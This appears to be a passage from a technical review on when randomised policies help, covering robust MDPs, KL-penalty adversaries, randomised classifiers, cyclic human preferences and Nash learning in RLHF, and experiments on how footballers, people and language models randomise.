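These results concern stationary policies, which use the same probabilities at every visit to a state. An agent that can remember or count may not need to randomise. In Grand-Clément's simplest case, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions in a single state. One action gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the agent doesn't know which. The table gives worst-case returns for this case and two variants, with a discount factor of 0.9. In the middle column, the two rewards may be any fixed non-negative numbers that add up to 1. In the last column, the adversary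 picks a new pair of such numbers at every step, knowing the policy and all earlier draws.

| Policy | One action always pays 1, the other 0 | Any fixed pair adding up to 1 | New pair at every step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fixed schedule | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair coin at every step | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Try a fixed action, then keep the better one | 9 | 5 | 0 |
| Try an action at random, then keep the better one | 9.5 | 5 | 0.5 |

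At each step, the schedule picks the action that has had less discounted weight so far. Over time, this divides the weight equally, so it matters little which action gives more reward. The two policies that begin by trying an action assume that the agent sees its rewards.

If the rewards never change, the agent soon learns which action is better, and choosing at random adds only 0.5 at the first step. In the middle column, the adversary can make both actions give a reward of 0.5, so there is nothing to learn. A deterministic policy does as well as a random one there, but it needs memory. The agent has to keep choosing at random only when the adversary can respond at every step.

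According to *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026), when sets are not rectangular, the best policies may have to both randomise and use the full history, and even calculating the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard. This difficulty is one reason much of the research assumes sa-rectangular sets. Another is that a random policy can be hard to justify to the people it affects. Grand-Clément gives the example of a doctor who would have to explain why a medical treatment was chosen partly at random. An engineer who adopts an sa-rectangular model to avoid having to justify a random policy gets a more pessimistic guarantee, 0.4 instead of 0.6 in the example with two payoffs.

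### A penalty that acts like an adversary

Training with a KL penalty produces a stochastic policy even if nobody is changing the rewards. Several papers show that this policy is also the best response to a particular imaginary adversary. *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust* (Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka, 2021) analyses penalties of this kind in general, and *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward the adversary can make.

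As before, β is the weight of the KL penalty and π_ref the reference policy. The adversary cuts the reward of each action a by an amount c(a), where a negative cut is a raise. In each state, his cuts must satisfy

sum over actions of π_ref(a) × exp(c(a)/β) ≤ 1.

For any policy π, the most damaging cut that he can make is

c(a) = β × ln(π(a)/π_ref(a)).

The adversary lowers the reward for actions that the policy takes more often than the reference policy does, and raises it for the others. Averaged over the policy's actions, these changes lower the reward by β × KL(π‖π_ref), which is the penalty. Maximising reward minus the penalty is therefore the same as maximising reward against this adversary.

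Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the result with one choice between rewards of 1.1 and 0.8. The numbers below use a fair coin as the reference and β = 1.

| | First action | Second action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original reward | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Probability under the best policy | 0.574 | 0.426 |
| Adversary's change | −0.139 | +0.161 |
| Reward after the change | 0.961 | 0.961 |

The adversary leaves the agent indifferent between its actions, as a player does in a mixed equilibrium. The policy guarantees an expected reward of at least 0.961 under every reward change in the set. Always taking the first action would guarantee only 0.407, because the adversary could cut that action's reward by almost ln 2 = 0.693 if it also raised the second action's reward enough.

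This adversary, too, must act before the agent draws its action. If he saw the draw first, he could cut the reward for the chosen action by almost 0.693. The mixed policy would then average about 0.28, and the agent would do better by always taking the first action.

In a task with many steps, the same trade-off applies in every state. Brekelmans and colleagues trained an agent in a grid world where it earned 5 for reaching a pill and lost 1 for stepping into water. In the square beside the pill, the adversary lowered the reward for moving to the pill and raised the reward for moving towards the water. When the penalty was weak, the adversary could change the rewards only slightly, and the policy was almost deterministic.

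Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, prove a similar result for entropy bonuses. They also trained a simulated robot to push a puck to a goal, then put an obstacle in the way. The policy trained with an entropy bonus used many routes and often got round the obstacle, while the deterministic policy from ordinary training almost always hit it. Random routes helped because the robot had not learned to react to obstacles. A deterministic policy trained with obstacles could have steered round them.

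### What the equivalence leaves open

Designers often worry that the reward they wrote down is wrong. The equivalence protects against such errors only if they are inside the adversary's set, and the penalty determines that set without any information about which errors are likely.

Suppose the true reward of the first action in the table is 0, not 1.1. This cut of 1.1 is outside the set, because the adversary can lower either action's reward by at most about 0.693, however much he raises the other's. The trained policy then earns 0.426 × 0.8 = 0.34, far below the 0.961 guaranteed for rewards in the set. Choosing between the actions with a fair coin would earn 0.4, and always taking the second action would earn 0.8.

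The set also excludes errors that overstate every reward. Its constraint means the average cut under the reference policy can't be positive, so the adversary has to offset any cuts by raising other rewards. If both true rewards were 0.1 lower than the designer thought, the same policy would still be a reasonable choice, but it would earn 0.872, which is less than its guarantee.

The adversary can cut the reward for any one action a by at most β × ln(1/π_ref(a)). With the common penalty weight of β = 0.001, this limit is about 0.014 for an answer that the reference language model gives once in a million tries. If a checker wrongly gives such an answer a reward of 1, the error is about 70 times larger than the guarantee covers.

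The same policy can also come with different guarantees. An entropy bonus of weight 1 produces the policy in the table, since it differs from the KL penalty only by a constant. But the adversary's constraint then lacks the reference probabilities, so he can't leave the rewards unchanged. The worst he can do is raise both to 1.654. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that their method is not robust for the reward on which it trains, and Brekelmans and colleagues recommend analysing the KL penalty instead. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) derives the penalty from the set of possible rewards. This approach is more useful to a designer who knows something about the likely errors.

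### Classifiers under attack

An image classifier can also face an adversary. Changes to a picture that are too small for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel it. Choosing the label partly at random might make these attacks harder to plan.

In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues treated the contest between classifier and attacker as a zero-sum game. They found no equilibrium when both were deterministic, and argued that some randomised classifier outperforms any deterministic one. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small pictures, their randomised defence was 55% accurate under a strong attack, compared with 42% for adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked pictures. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) extended the theory to a broader class of randomised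 classifiers.

Randomness does not always help. It cannot improve on a deterministic classifier that withstands every permitted attack. Even where choosing randomly among the available classifiers beats using any one of them, a deterministic combination of them may do better still.

Suppose 60 of 100 pictures show cats and 40 show dogs. The designer has two classifiers. An attacker can alter any picture to fool either one, but no single change fools both. Each classifier alone is 0% accurate under attack. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives 50% accuracy, provided the attacker doesn't see how the coin lands. The rule "answer cat if either classifier answers cat" gives 60%, because it labels every cat correctly and every dog wrongly.

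A similar rule exists whenever there are two labels, such as "cat" and "dog", and the attacker can make any change within a fixed limit. Any random classifier can be turned into a deterministic one that answers "cat" whenever the random one would do so with a probability above some threshold. On a picture of a cat, the attacker's best change lowers that probability as far as possible, say to 0.7. The random classifier is then right 70% of the time, and the deterministic one is right for every threshold below 0.7, which is 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. The same holds for pictures of dogs. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic classifiers are therefore as accurate under attack as the random one, so some threshold gives a deterministic classifier that is at least as accurate.

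In matching pennies, fixing the random seed fails if the opponent discovers it. Fixing the threshold is safe here because knowing it doesn't help the attacker, who can do no better than minimise the probability of the right label, whatever the threshold.

*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives a practical way to remove the randomness from classifiers that add random noise to a picture before labelling it. The designer draws many noise samples once, keeps them, and has the classifier label each picture by majority vote across them. If the random classifier is right two-thirds of the time on an attacked picture, a vote over 101 samples has a more than 99.9% chance of being right. The attacker may know the samples, so the designer needs enough of them for the vote to stay correct under every change the attacker could make. The paper's main reason for removing the randomness is that in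 critical decisions the same input should always get the same label.

Voting takes more computation, since the classifier has to process each picture many times, while a random classifier processes it once. Mixing can therefore still be better when the designer has only a few classifiers and can run only one per picture. How well mixing works also depends on how often the attacker can try. If each attempt has a one-in-three chance of fooling a random classifier, and the classifier makes a fresh draw each time, an attacker who submits the picture ten times has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

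## Human preferences that form a cycle

A random policy can be worthwhile when an adversary sets the rewards, and also when people disagree. Most language models learn partly from human choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A second network, the reward model, learns to give answers scores that predict these choices, and developers then train the language model to maximise its score. Once the scores are fixed, the averaging argument applies and some single answer is optimal. But a majority's choices may not fit any set of scores.

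### Fitting a score to choices

Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If two answers have rewards r₁ and r₂, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁)).

Equal rewards give 50%, and a lead of 1 gives 73%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable.

Suppose 100 people rank three answers, A, B and C, as follows.

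| Number of people | Ranking, best first |
| --- | --- |
| 20 | A, B, C |
| 25 | B, C, A |
| 35 | C, A, B |
| 20 | B, A, C |

Of the 100 people, 55 prefer A to B, 65 prefer B to C, and 60 prefer C to A. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. Voting theorists call this a Condorcet cycle, after the eighteenth-century French philosopher who described it.

If the trainers collect the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted share of wins equal its actual share. B wins 55% of its comparisons (45% against A and 65% against C), while A and C each win 47.5%. A and C therefore get the same reward, and B gets ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more. The fitted model predicts that 55% of people prefer B to A, but only 45% do.

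A policy that maximises this reward always gives B, although a majority would rather have A. Other scores would not help, because whichever answer comes top, a majority prefers one of the other two. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, that if there are no exact ties, some set of scores agrees with every majority preference exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle.

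Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain why B comes first. With enough data, and if each answer's score can be set independently, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is the Borda count, a voting rule whose result depends on which alternatives are in the data. If annotators compare five answers, three of which are different wordings of A, C comes first because it does well against A.

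Even without a cycle, the Borda count can fail to rank a majority's favourite first. In an example from Liu and colleagues, two of five annotators rank three answers in the order X, Y, Z, and the other three rank them Z, X, Y. Z beats each of the others by three votes to two. But X wins 70% of its comparisons and Z only 60%, so the reward model ranks X first.

### A game between two policies

Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the pairwise choices directly. Two policies answer the same prompt, and a randomly chosen person picks the answer they prefer. A policy's payoff is its probability of winning, which is one half if the answers are the same. The aim is to find the policy with the best worst-case payoff. That payoff is one half, by the minimax theorem and because the two players are in identical positions.

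Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which a policy gives A, B and C. In the example, its probability of winning differs from one half by

- 0.10c − 0.05b against a rival that always gives A,
- 0.05a − 0.15c against a rival that always gives B,
- 0.15b − 0.10a against a rival that always gives C.

If no answer beats a policy more than half the time, none of the three can be negative. This requires c ≥ b/2, a ≥ 3c and b ≥ 2a/3. These give a ≥ 3c ≥ 3b/2 ≥ a, so all three inequalities must hold with equality. The only solution is to give A with probability 1/2, B with probability 1/3 and C with probability 1/6.

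This policy wins exactly half the time against every answer, and therefore against every policy, whereas always giving B wins only 45% of the time against always giving A. Each answer's probability is proportional to the majority's margin between the other two. B beats C by 30 points, C beats A by 20 and A beats B by 10, so the probabilities of A, B and C are in the ratio 3:2:1. The policy gives A most often, although A tied for the lowest score under the reward model.

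If the margins double, A beats B 60 to 40, B beats C 80 to 20 and C beats A 70 to 30. The equilibrium and the option that the reward model scores highest stay the same. But a single group of people with consistent rankings could not produce these figures. Any one ranking matches at most two of the three majorities, so the three winning shares can add up to at most 200%, and these add up to 210%. Some people would have to choose inconsistently, or different people would have to judge different pairs.

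The separate-choice condition holds in this game, but the fixed-reward condition fails because an answer's chance of winning depends on the rival policy's answers. As in matching pennies, no random policy beats the best deterministic one against a rival that never changes, such as the fixed reference model that trainers often use to measure win rates. For example, against a rival that gives A, B and C equally often, always giving B wins 53% of the time, more than any other policy.

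Voting theorists had found the same solution decades earlier. Halpern and colleagues credit Kreweras with the idea and Fishburn with developing it systematically, under the name of maximal lotteries. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over candidates that has a nonnegative expected majority margin against every other distribution. For one prompt, with finitely many answers and no KL penalty, it is the policy that Nash learning is designed to find. Unlike the Borda count, it is unaffected by exact copies of an answer. If A appears three times, the copies share its probability of 1/2 and the other answers keep theirs. Near-copies can still affect the result.

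*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) tests the idea on a language model. After training with a simulated population whose preferences over three colours formed a cycle, the model gave each colour about a third of the time.

### When the equilibrium is mixed

A cycle does not always make randomness necessary. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers. 51% of people prefer the first to the second, 51% prefer the second to the third, and 54% prefer the third to the first. But majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer the fourth answer to the other three. The equilibrium is therefore always to give the fourth answer, despite the cycle among the others.

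A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no two answers tie, every equilibrium is mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. If there is one, always giving it wins more than half the time against any other policy, so no other policy can be an equilibrium. If there is none, every answer loses to some other answer, so a rival can beat any deterministic policy by giving the answer that defeats it.

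A mixed equilibrium then uses at least three answers, but may leave out others in a cycle. In another example, four answers form a single cycle, and the equilibrium gives three of them with probability 1/3 each and never gives the fourth. Nash learning therefore doesn't guarantee that every minority view will appear in the answers.

### How likely a winner is

With three answers, cycles are fairly rare under simple assumptions. Liu and colleagues simulated random ways of dividing a population among the six possible rankings, and about 6% produced a cycle. If there are no ties, the same share has no Condorcet winner.

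Liu and colleagues first consider a small, fixed panel of annotators ranking n answers, and assume that each annotator is equally likely to hold any ranking, independently of the others. As n grows, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast. The probability of a Condorcet winner falls to zero more slowly: ignoring logarithmic factors, it falls like 1/√n with three annotators and like 1/n with any even number. With three annotators, a hundred times as many answers makes a winner only about ten times less likely. A panel's preferences can therefore easily contain a cycle and still have a winner, in which case the equilibrium is deterministic.

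The same rates provably hold for the Luce model, in which some answers are better than others. Each answer has a positive weight, and an annotator builds a ranking from the top by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight. The proof requires the weights to stay between fixed limits as n grows, so no answer can be vastly better than the rest.

These results depend heavily on the panel being small. Under the Luce model, the probability that a person ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is the Bradley–Terry formula. A large enough population therefore has no cycle unless the weights are equal. Suppose three answers have weights of 4, 2 and 1. In the population, two-thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two-thirds prefer the second to the third, and four-fifths prefer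 the first to the third. A panel of three people would still show a cycle about 2.5% of the time by chance. A policy that randomises because of such a cycle reflects sampling error rather than a real division of opinion.

### Training the policy

In practice, Nash learning also includes a KL penalty of weight β for each policy's departure from the reference model. At the equilibrium of this modified game, the probability of an answer y is proportional to

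π_ref(y) × exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the probability that y wins against the equilibrium policy itself. This is the same formula as for ordinary training with a KL penalty, except that a win rate that depends on the policy replaces the fixed reward. The table compares the two in the example with 100 people, using a reference model that gives all three answers equally often.

| β | Reward model: probability of B | Nash learning: A | Nash learning: B | Nash learning: C |
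| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.251 |
| 0.01 | above 0.9999 | 0.472 | 0.370 | 0.159 |
| 0.001 | above 0.9999 | 0.498 | 0.337 | 0.165 |

The two methods scale the penalty differently, so only the trends are comparable. As the penalty weakens, reward maximisation concentrates on B, while Nash learning approaches probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

Self-play can circle this equilibrium, as it does in matching pennies, and averaging past policies is impractical for a language model. Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, make the current policy converge by looking one step ahead:

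1. Estimate how often each answer wins against the current policy, and take a trial step towards the answers that win more.
2. Estimate how often each answer wins against the trial policy.
3. Go back to the current policy and take the real step, using the win rates from step 2.

Each player therefore responds to the strategy the opponent is about to play. In matching pennies, looking ahead in this way shrinks the players' distance from equilibrium by about 2% per step, even without a penalty and with the same step size that made them spiral outwards.

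Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, the error in the penalised game shrinks by a constant proportion per step. With noisy win rates, it shrinks at the same rate, but only down to a level that depends on the noise. For the original game, the number of steps needed is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted error. The proof requires a learning rate smaller than one over twice the number of possible answers. A language model can produce so many answers that the guarantee doesn't cover any learning rate trainers would use.

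They then tested the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small open language model, with prompts about safety. The method's two best versions won 77% of comparisons with the reference model. The best versions from Nash-MD, Munos and colleagues' method, won 73%, and the new method beat them in 53% to 56% of direct comparisons. Another small model, trained on public preference data, judged the comparisons, and all the competing methods were also forms of Nash learning. The experiment therefore supports the look-ahead step, but it doesn't show that people would prefer the result to a model trained on a reward.

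*Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. For each prompt, the model generates eight images, and five automatic scorers rank them. Training makes the image with the best average rank more likely and the one with the worst less likely, while keeping the model close to both the original model and its own previous version.

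With the image generator SDXL, the trained model beat the original in 77.7% of comparisons on one standard set of prompts and 77.0% on a second. An online version of direct preference optimisation, which is based on the Bradley–Terry model, reached 74.2% and 72.0%. The same five scorers supplied both the training signal and these results. Ranking images by average rank is a form of Borda count, so the preferences within each group of eight could not form a cycle. In tests on a smaller generator, the method worked best when it gave equal weight to the original model and the previous version. The gain probably comes from this moving anchor rather than from better handling of cyclic preferences.

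### How common cycles are

The case for Nash learning would be stronger with evidence that people's judgements of model answers often form cycles. Liu and colleagues cite a real cycle that Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001, but it was in voters' preferences. Zhou and colleagues describe their judge's preferences as non-transitive because one method beat Nash-MD directly but did worse than Nash-MD against the reference model. Both methods beat the reference model, so the three can still be ranked consistently. These results conflict with a single set of Bradley–Terry scores but do not form a Condorcet cycle.

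*Beyond Arrow* (2026) found cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. The "voters" were measures such as accuracy, running time and output length. A subject counted if any set of three measures gave a cycle, which makes a high count less surprising.

Trainers increasingly use language models as judges, and a model's repeated choices can also form cycles. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains these cycles as the result of a mixture of several consistent rankings, with each sampled choice following one of them. A single model can therefore produce cycles in the same way as the 100 people in the example.

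None of this work measures how often people's judgements of model answers form cycles, and ordinary preference data are poorly suited to measuring this. Annotators compare only a few answers per prompt, so the data rarely include all three comparisons needed to reveal a cycle. Researchers would also need about 400 people to compare the same two answers to tell a 55% majority from an even split with reasonable confidence.

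### What one user gets

A policy that no other policy beats on average may still disappoint individual users. In the example, the equilibrium policy gives people their favourite answer 31% of the time and their least favourite also 31% of the time. Always giving B would give 45% of people their favourite and 35% their least favourite. If the model could identify each user's group, it could give everyone their favourite without randomising. The policy randomises because the model cannot tell the groups apart, much as a memoryless agent randomises when it cannot tell states apart.

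The model could also offer several answers and let the user choose. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that a suitable policy offering k answers can win with probability k/(k + 1), which is 2/3 for two answers and 9/10 for nine. Sampling repeatedly from the Nash policy doesn't give this improvement. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, the Nash policy always gives the first, so extra samples don't help the minority.

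### Shares that follow the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, reject both reward maximisation and Nash learning because of how they handle the same near-tie. If a few people change their minds, either method can switch from always giving one answer to always giving the other. Kim and colleagues propose that each answer's probability should roughly follow the share of people who rank it first.

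Pairwise choices don't reveal that share exactly. In the example, A is the favourite of 20 people, B of 45 and C of 35. But suppose 40 people ranked the answers A > B > C, 25 ranked them B > C > A, 15 ranked them C > A > B, and 20 ranked them C > B > A. Every pairwise result would be the same, yet A would be the favourite of 40 people and B of only 25.

Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper limit on each answer's share of first choices. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each alternative, so this share can't exceed the answer's lowest pairwise result. The limits are 0.40 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.35 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.20, gives probabilities of 0.333, 0.375 and 0.292. Each answer's probability is then at least 1/1.20, or 83%, of its true share of first choices.

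On 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional rule won 60% of comparisons with a uniformly random choice, while reward maximisation won 78% and Nash learning 77%. On average over repeated runs, the proportional rule gave every film a probability of at least 49% of its share of first choices. The other two methods gave at least one film with supporters a probability of zero.

No rule can both always give a Condorcet winner and leave some probability for everyone else's favourite, so some loss is unavoidable. Proportional shares also don't make a single user more likely to be satisfied. If users split 51–49 between two answers, the proportional policy gives them their favourite 50.02% of the time, compared with 51% for always giving the majority's answer. The argument for proportionality therefore has to rest on fair representation across many conversations, or on stability when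 opinions are close.

### If utilities were known

Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much. If trainers knew each person's utility for each answer, a number for how much they value it, they could add up the utilities for each answer. Halpern and colleagues note that maximising the total would then be straightforward. Each answer's total would be a fixed reward, so always giving the answer with the highest total would be optimal, even if majority preferences formed a cycle.

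Suppose everyone in the example values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.5 and their last at 0. The average utilities are 0.475 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.475 for C. The best policy therefore always gives B, while the Nash policy averages only 0.5. But if the 35 people who rank C first valued A at 0.9 instead of 0.5, A would average 0.615 and always giving A would be best. People who always pick the answer they value more would make the same choices in both cases, so trainers who see only comparisons can't tell which answer to give.

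Nash learning has an advantage when utilities are unknown. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues for people whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and whose choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with their utilities multiplied by η. The larger η is, the more reliably people pick the answer they value more. For large η, the best possible average utility can be at least about η times what a policy trained on a reward model achieves. With one comparison per person, Nash learning guarantees that the best possible average utility is at most about η/2 times what it achieves, and no method can guarantee a smaller ratio.

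Even when utilities are known, the argument for a deterministic optimum assumes that they are added up. Suppose two groups of equal size want different answers, and each values its own at 1 and the other's at 0. Trainers who cared about fairness might maximise the product of the groups' expected utilities. Always giving the same answer makes this product 0, while choosing between the two with a fair coin makes it 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The product is not linear in the policy's probabilities, so the averaging argument doesn't apply, and the best policy is random even though nobody's preferences form a cycle.

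## How well footballers and language models randomise

A player who has worked out the right mix of actions still has to choose each one at the right rate, without a pattern that an opponent can learn. Some professional athletes come close to this, but most people in laboratory experiments don't, and language models do even worse unless they get help.

### Penalty kicks

A penalty kick in football is close to a game of matching pennies. The ball reaches the goal so quickly that the goalkeeper has to choose a side without seeing where it is going. He wants to choose the same side as the kicker, who wants to choose a different one.

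*Professionals play minimax* (Palacios-Huerta, 2003) analysed 1,417 penalty kicks from professional matches. A right-footed kicker's natural side is the left. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Keeper dives to the kicker's natural side | Keeper dives to the other side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kicker aims at his natural side | 69.9 | 92.9 |
| Kicker aims at the other side | 95.0 | 58.3 |

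If the kicker aims at his natural side with probability p, his chance of scoring is

- 0.699p + 0.950(1 − p) when the keeper dives to that side,
- 0.929p + 0.583(1 − p) when the keeper dives to the other side.

A penalty kicker who aims at his natural side with probability 0.615 scores 79.6% of the time, whichever way the keeper dives. If he always aimed there and keepers knew it, he would score only 69.9% of the time.

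Players came very close to the equilibrium. Kickers aimed at their natural side 60.0% of the time, against a predicted 61.5%. Keepers dived to that side 57.7% of the time, against a predicted 58.0%.

These totals could be the same if 60% of kickers always aimed at their natural side and the rest never did, even though every kicker would then be predictable. Palacios-Huerta therefore also tested individual players. In equilibrium, a kicker should have the same scoring rate on both sides, because otherwise he could gain by using the better side more. His choices should also be independent over time. A kicker who uses his natural side 60% of the time should change sides after 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of his kicks. If he changes much more often, a keeper can use his last kick to predict the next one.

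The players passed both tests. Their scoring rates were statistically identical across strategies, and their choices were serially independent. Palacios-Huerta reports that the tests had substantial power to detect other kinds of play. They could still miss a moderate mistake by one player, because with 50 kicks the gap between his two scoring rates has a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

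Other professionals randomise less well. Top tennis players win about equally often with serves to either side, but they switch sides too often. Kovash and Levitt, in *Professionals Do Not Play Minimax*, examined more than three million baseball pitches and 125,000 plays in American football. Pitchers threw too many fastballs, football teams passed too little, and teams in both sports were less likely to repeat a choice they had just made. Kovash and Levitt estimate that correcting these errors could win a baseball team up to two more games a year. Penalty takers may do better because they can wait weeks between kicks, whereas a pitcher throws again within a minute, with his last pitch fresh in his mind.

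### People in the laboratory

In *Experientia Docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) brought professional footballers into a laboratory and gave them a game with the same structure as one they face in football. The professionals again played very close to equilibrium and made independent choices, while college students did not. The professionals' skill therefore carried over to an unfamiliar setting, but the comparison can't show whether they learned it through football or had it before they started playing.

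The students' difficulty goes beyond producing random sequences. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001), people played several games just once, including matching pennies. At first, Row won 80 cents and Column 40 if their choices matched, and the prizes were reversed if they didn't. The experimenters then changed only Row's prize for playing Top when Column played Left.

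| Row's prize for Top against Left | Top, equilibrium | Top, observed | Left, equilibrium | Left, observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

In equilibrium, Row's mix has to leave Column indifferent. Column's prizes are the same in all three games, so Row should play Top half the time in each. In the zero-sum game with unequal stakes, Row played Top less often because Column had to pay Row's larger prize, whereas here the experimenters pay it.

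When Top offered the large prize, nearly everyone in Row's position chose it. Column players chose Left 16% of the time, so Top was the better choice, earning Row an average of 85 cents compared with 74 for Bottom. But choosing Top so often made Row easy to predict. An opponent who always played Right would have earned 78 cents on average, compared with 60 in equilibrium.

Similar departures appeared in other games of this kind. *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games* (Goeree, Holt and Palfrey, 2002) explains them with a model in which players dislike risk and choose better actions more often, but not always. In the model, as in the experiment, a larger prize makes Row choose Top more often, although her equilibrium probabilities stay the same.

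### The same game for language models

In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) gave language models a scaled version of this game. The base prize, u, was a hypothetical $10, $100 or $1,000. Each cell below gives Row's prize, then Column's.

| | Left | Right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The multiplier k was 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top with probability p, Column expects u(2 − p) from Left and u(1 + p) from Right, which are equal at p = 1/2. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row expects u(1 + (k − 1)q) from Top and u(2 − q) from Bottom, which are equal at q = 1/k. So a larger k should change how often Column plays Left but not how often Row plays Top.

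Three of the six models have public weights (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning), and the other three are commercial (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). Foster calls the commercial models "frontier" models, but none is its maker's strongest, so the results may not hold for the strongest commercial models.

Foster started a fresh conversation for each decision and named the actions with neutral letters. The 12 versions of each prompt varied the letters and the order of the two options. With 40 replies per version, each open model made 8,640 decisions in the game under each condition. The commercial models gave 10 replies per version, or 2,160 decisions.

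When the models reasoned before answering and had no outside help, they made these choices:

| Model | Top as Row, k = 8 | Left as Column, k = 4 | Left as Column, k = 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equilibrium | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 19.4% | 16.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 33.6% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 99.7% | 16.2% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3.8 | 99.4% | 2.3% | 1.6% |
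| Nemotron 3.5 | 96.9% | 47.4% | 46.9% |

As Row, the models tried for the large prize about as often as the people in Goeree and Holt's experiment. As Column, Haiku and Gemma came close to equilibrium, but statistical tests rejected equilibrium play for every model in both roles at k = 4 and k = 8.

Some of the resemblance to people may come from memorisation. Gemini named Goeree or Holt in 42% of the Row replies that Foster checked at k = 4, so its training data evidently covered the experiment.

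### Averages that hide fixed choices

At k = 2, Gemma as Row chose whichever action the prompt listed first in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models did nearly the same. Foster had put each action first in half of the prompts, so all six models chose Top about half the time, which looks like equilibrium play. Nemotron's 47% for Left has a similar cause, since as Column it chose the first-listed action in 95.5% of its replies. Anyone who knows the prompt can predict such a model almost perfectly.

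The order mattered less for most models at higher k, because the payoffs then favoured one action. For 65 of its 72 Row prompts at k = 4 and k = 8, Gemma answered Top in all 40 replies.

The models could work through the theory. Foster read a sample of 68 replies in full, and all 16 from Gemma, all 12 from Qwen and all 20 from Haiku (all playing Column) worked through the equilibrium mix and then chose one action anyway. Many of those that chose Right cited its larger share in the equilibrium, although a 75% share means choosing Right at random with 75% probability. Replies that chose Left noted that both actions earned the same and broke the tie by the players' joint earnings. One Gemma reply said that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then added "But since I have to pick one" and chose Top.

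Taken alone, that reply is defensible. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium mix, both actions earn the same, and Foster's prompt describes a single decision without asking for randomness. The weakness appears when many people delegate the same decision to the same model, because an opponent who has met one copy can predict what the next will do. Two copies of Gemma in Row's position chose the same action 99% of the time at k = 8, while two equilibrium players would do so half the time.

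### Following a stated probability

In the game, a model may play badly because it chose the wrong mix or because it couldn't carry out the right one. Foster separated these causes with a second task that has no opponent. The prompt tells the model to choose one letter with probability π and another with probability 1 − π, for nine values of π from 1/100 to 99/100.

Without outside help, no model did this reliably. When they reasoned first, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen always chose the likelier letter whenever the two probabilities were unequal. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 expected from faithful sampling. The six models' average errors over the nine values of π ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 percentage points. A rule that always picks the likelier letter has an average error of at least 15.4 points, so the models hardly improved on it.

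Reasoning made at least one model worse, raising Qwen's average error from 9.1 points when it answered at once to 18.4 when it reasoned first. The reasoning often included an imagined random outcome, such as a coin landing on one side. A keyword search found one in 64.5% of Gemma's replies, but Gemma's final answer was never the less likely letter when the probabilities were unequal.

Yang and Zhang had found the same step in older and larger models in *Failure to Mix* (2025). They asked each model for a 1 with probability p and a 0 otherwise, 100 times for each value of p. All eight models switched abruptly from almost always answering 0 to almost always answering 1 near p = 0.5. At p = 0.45, only 2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies were 1.

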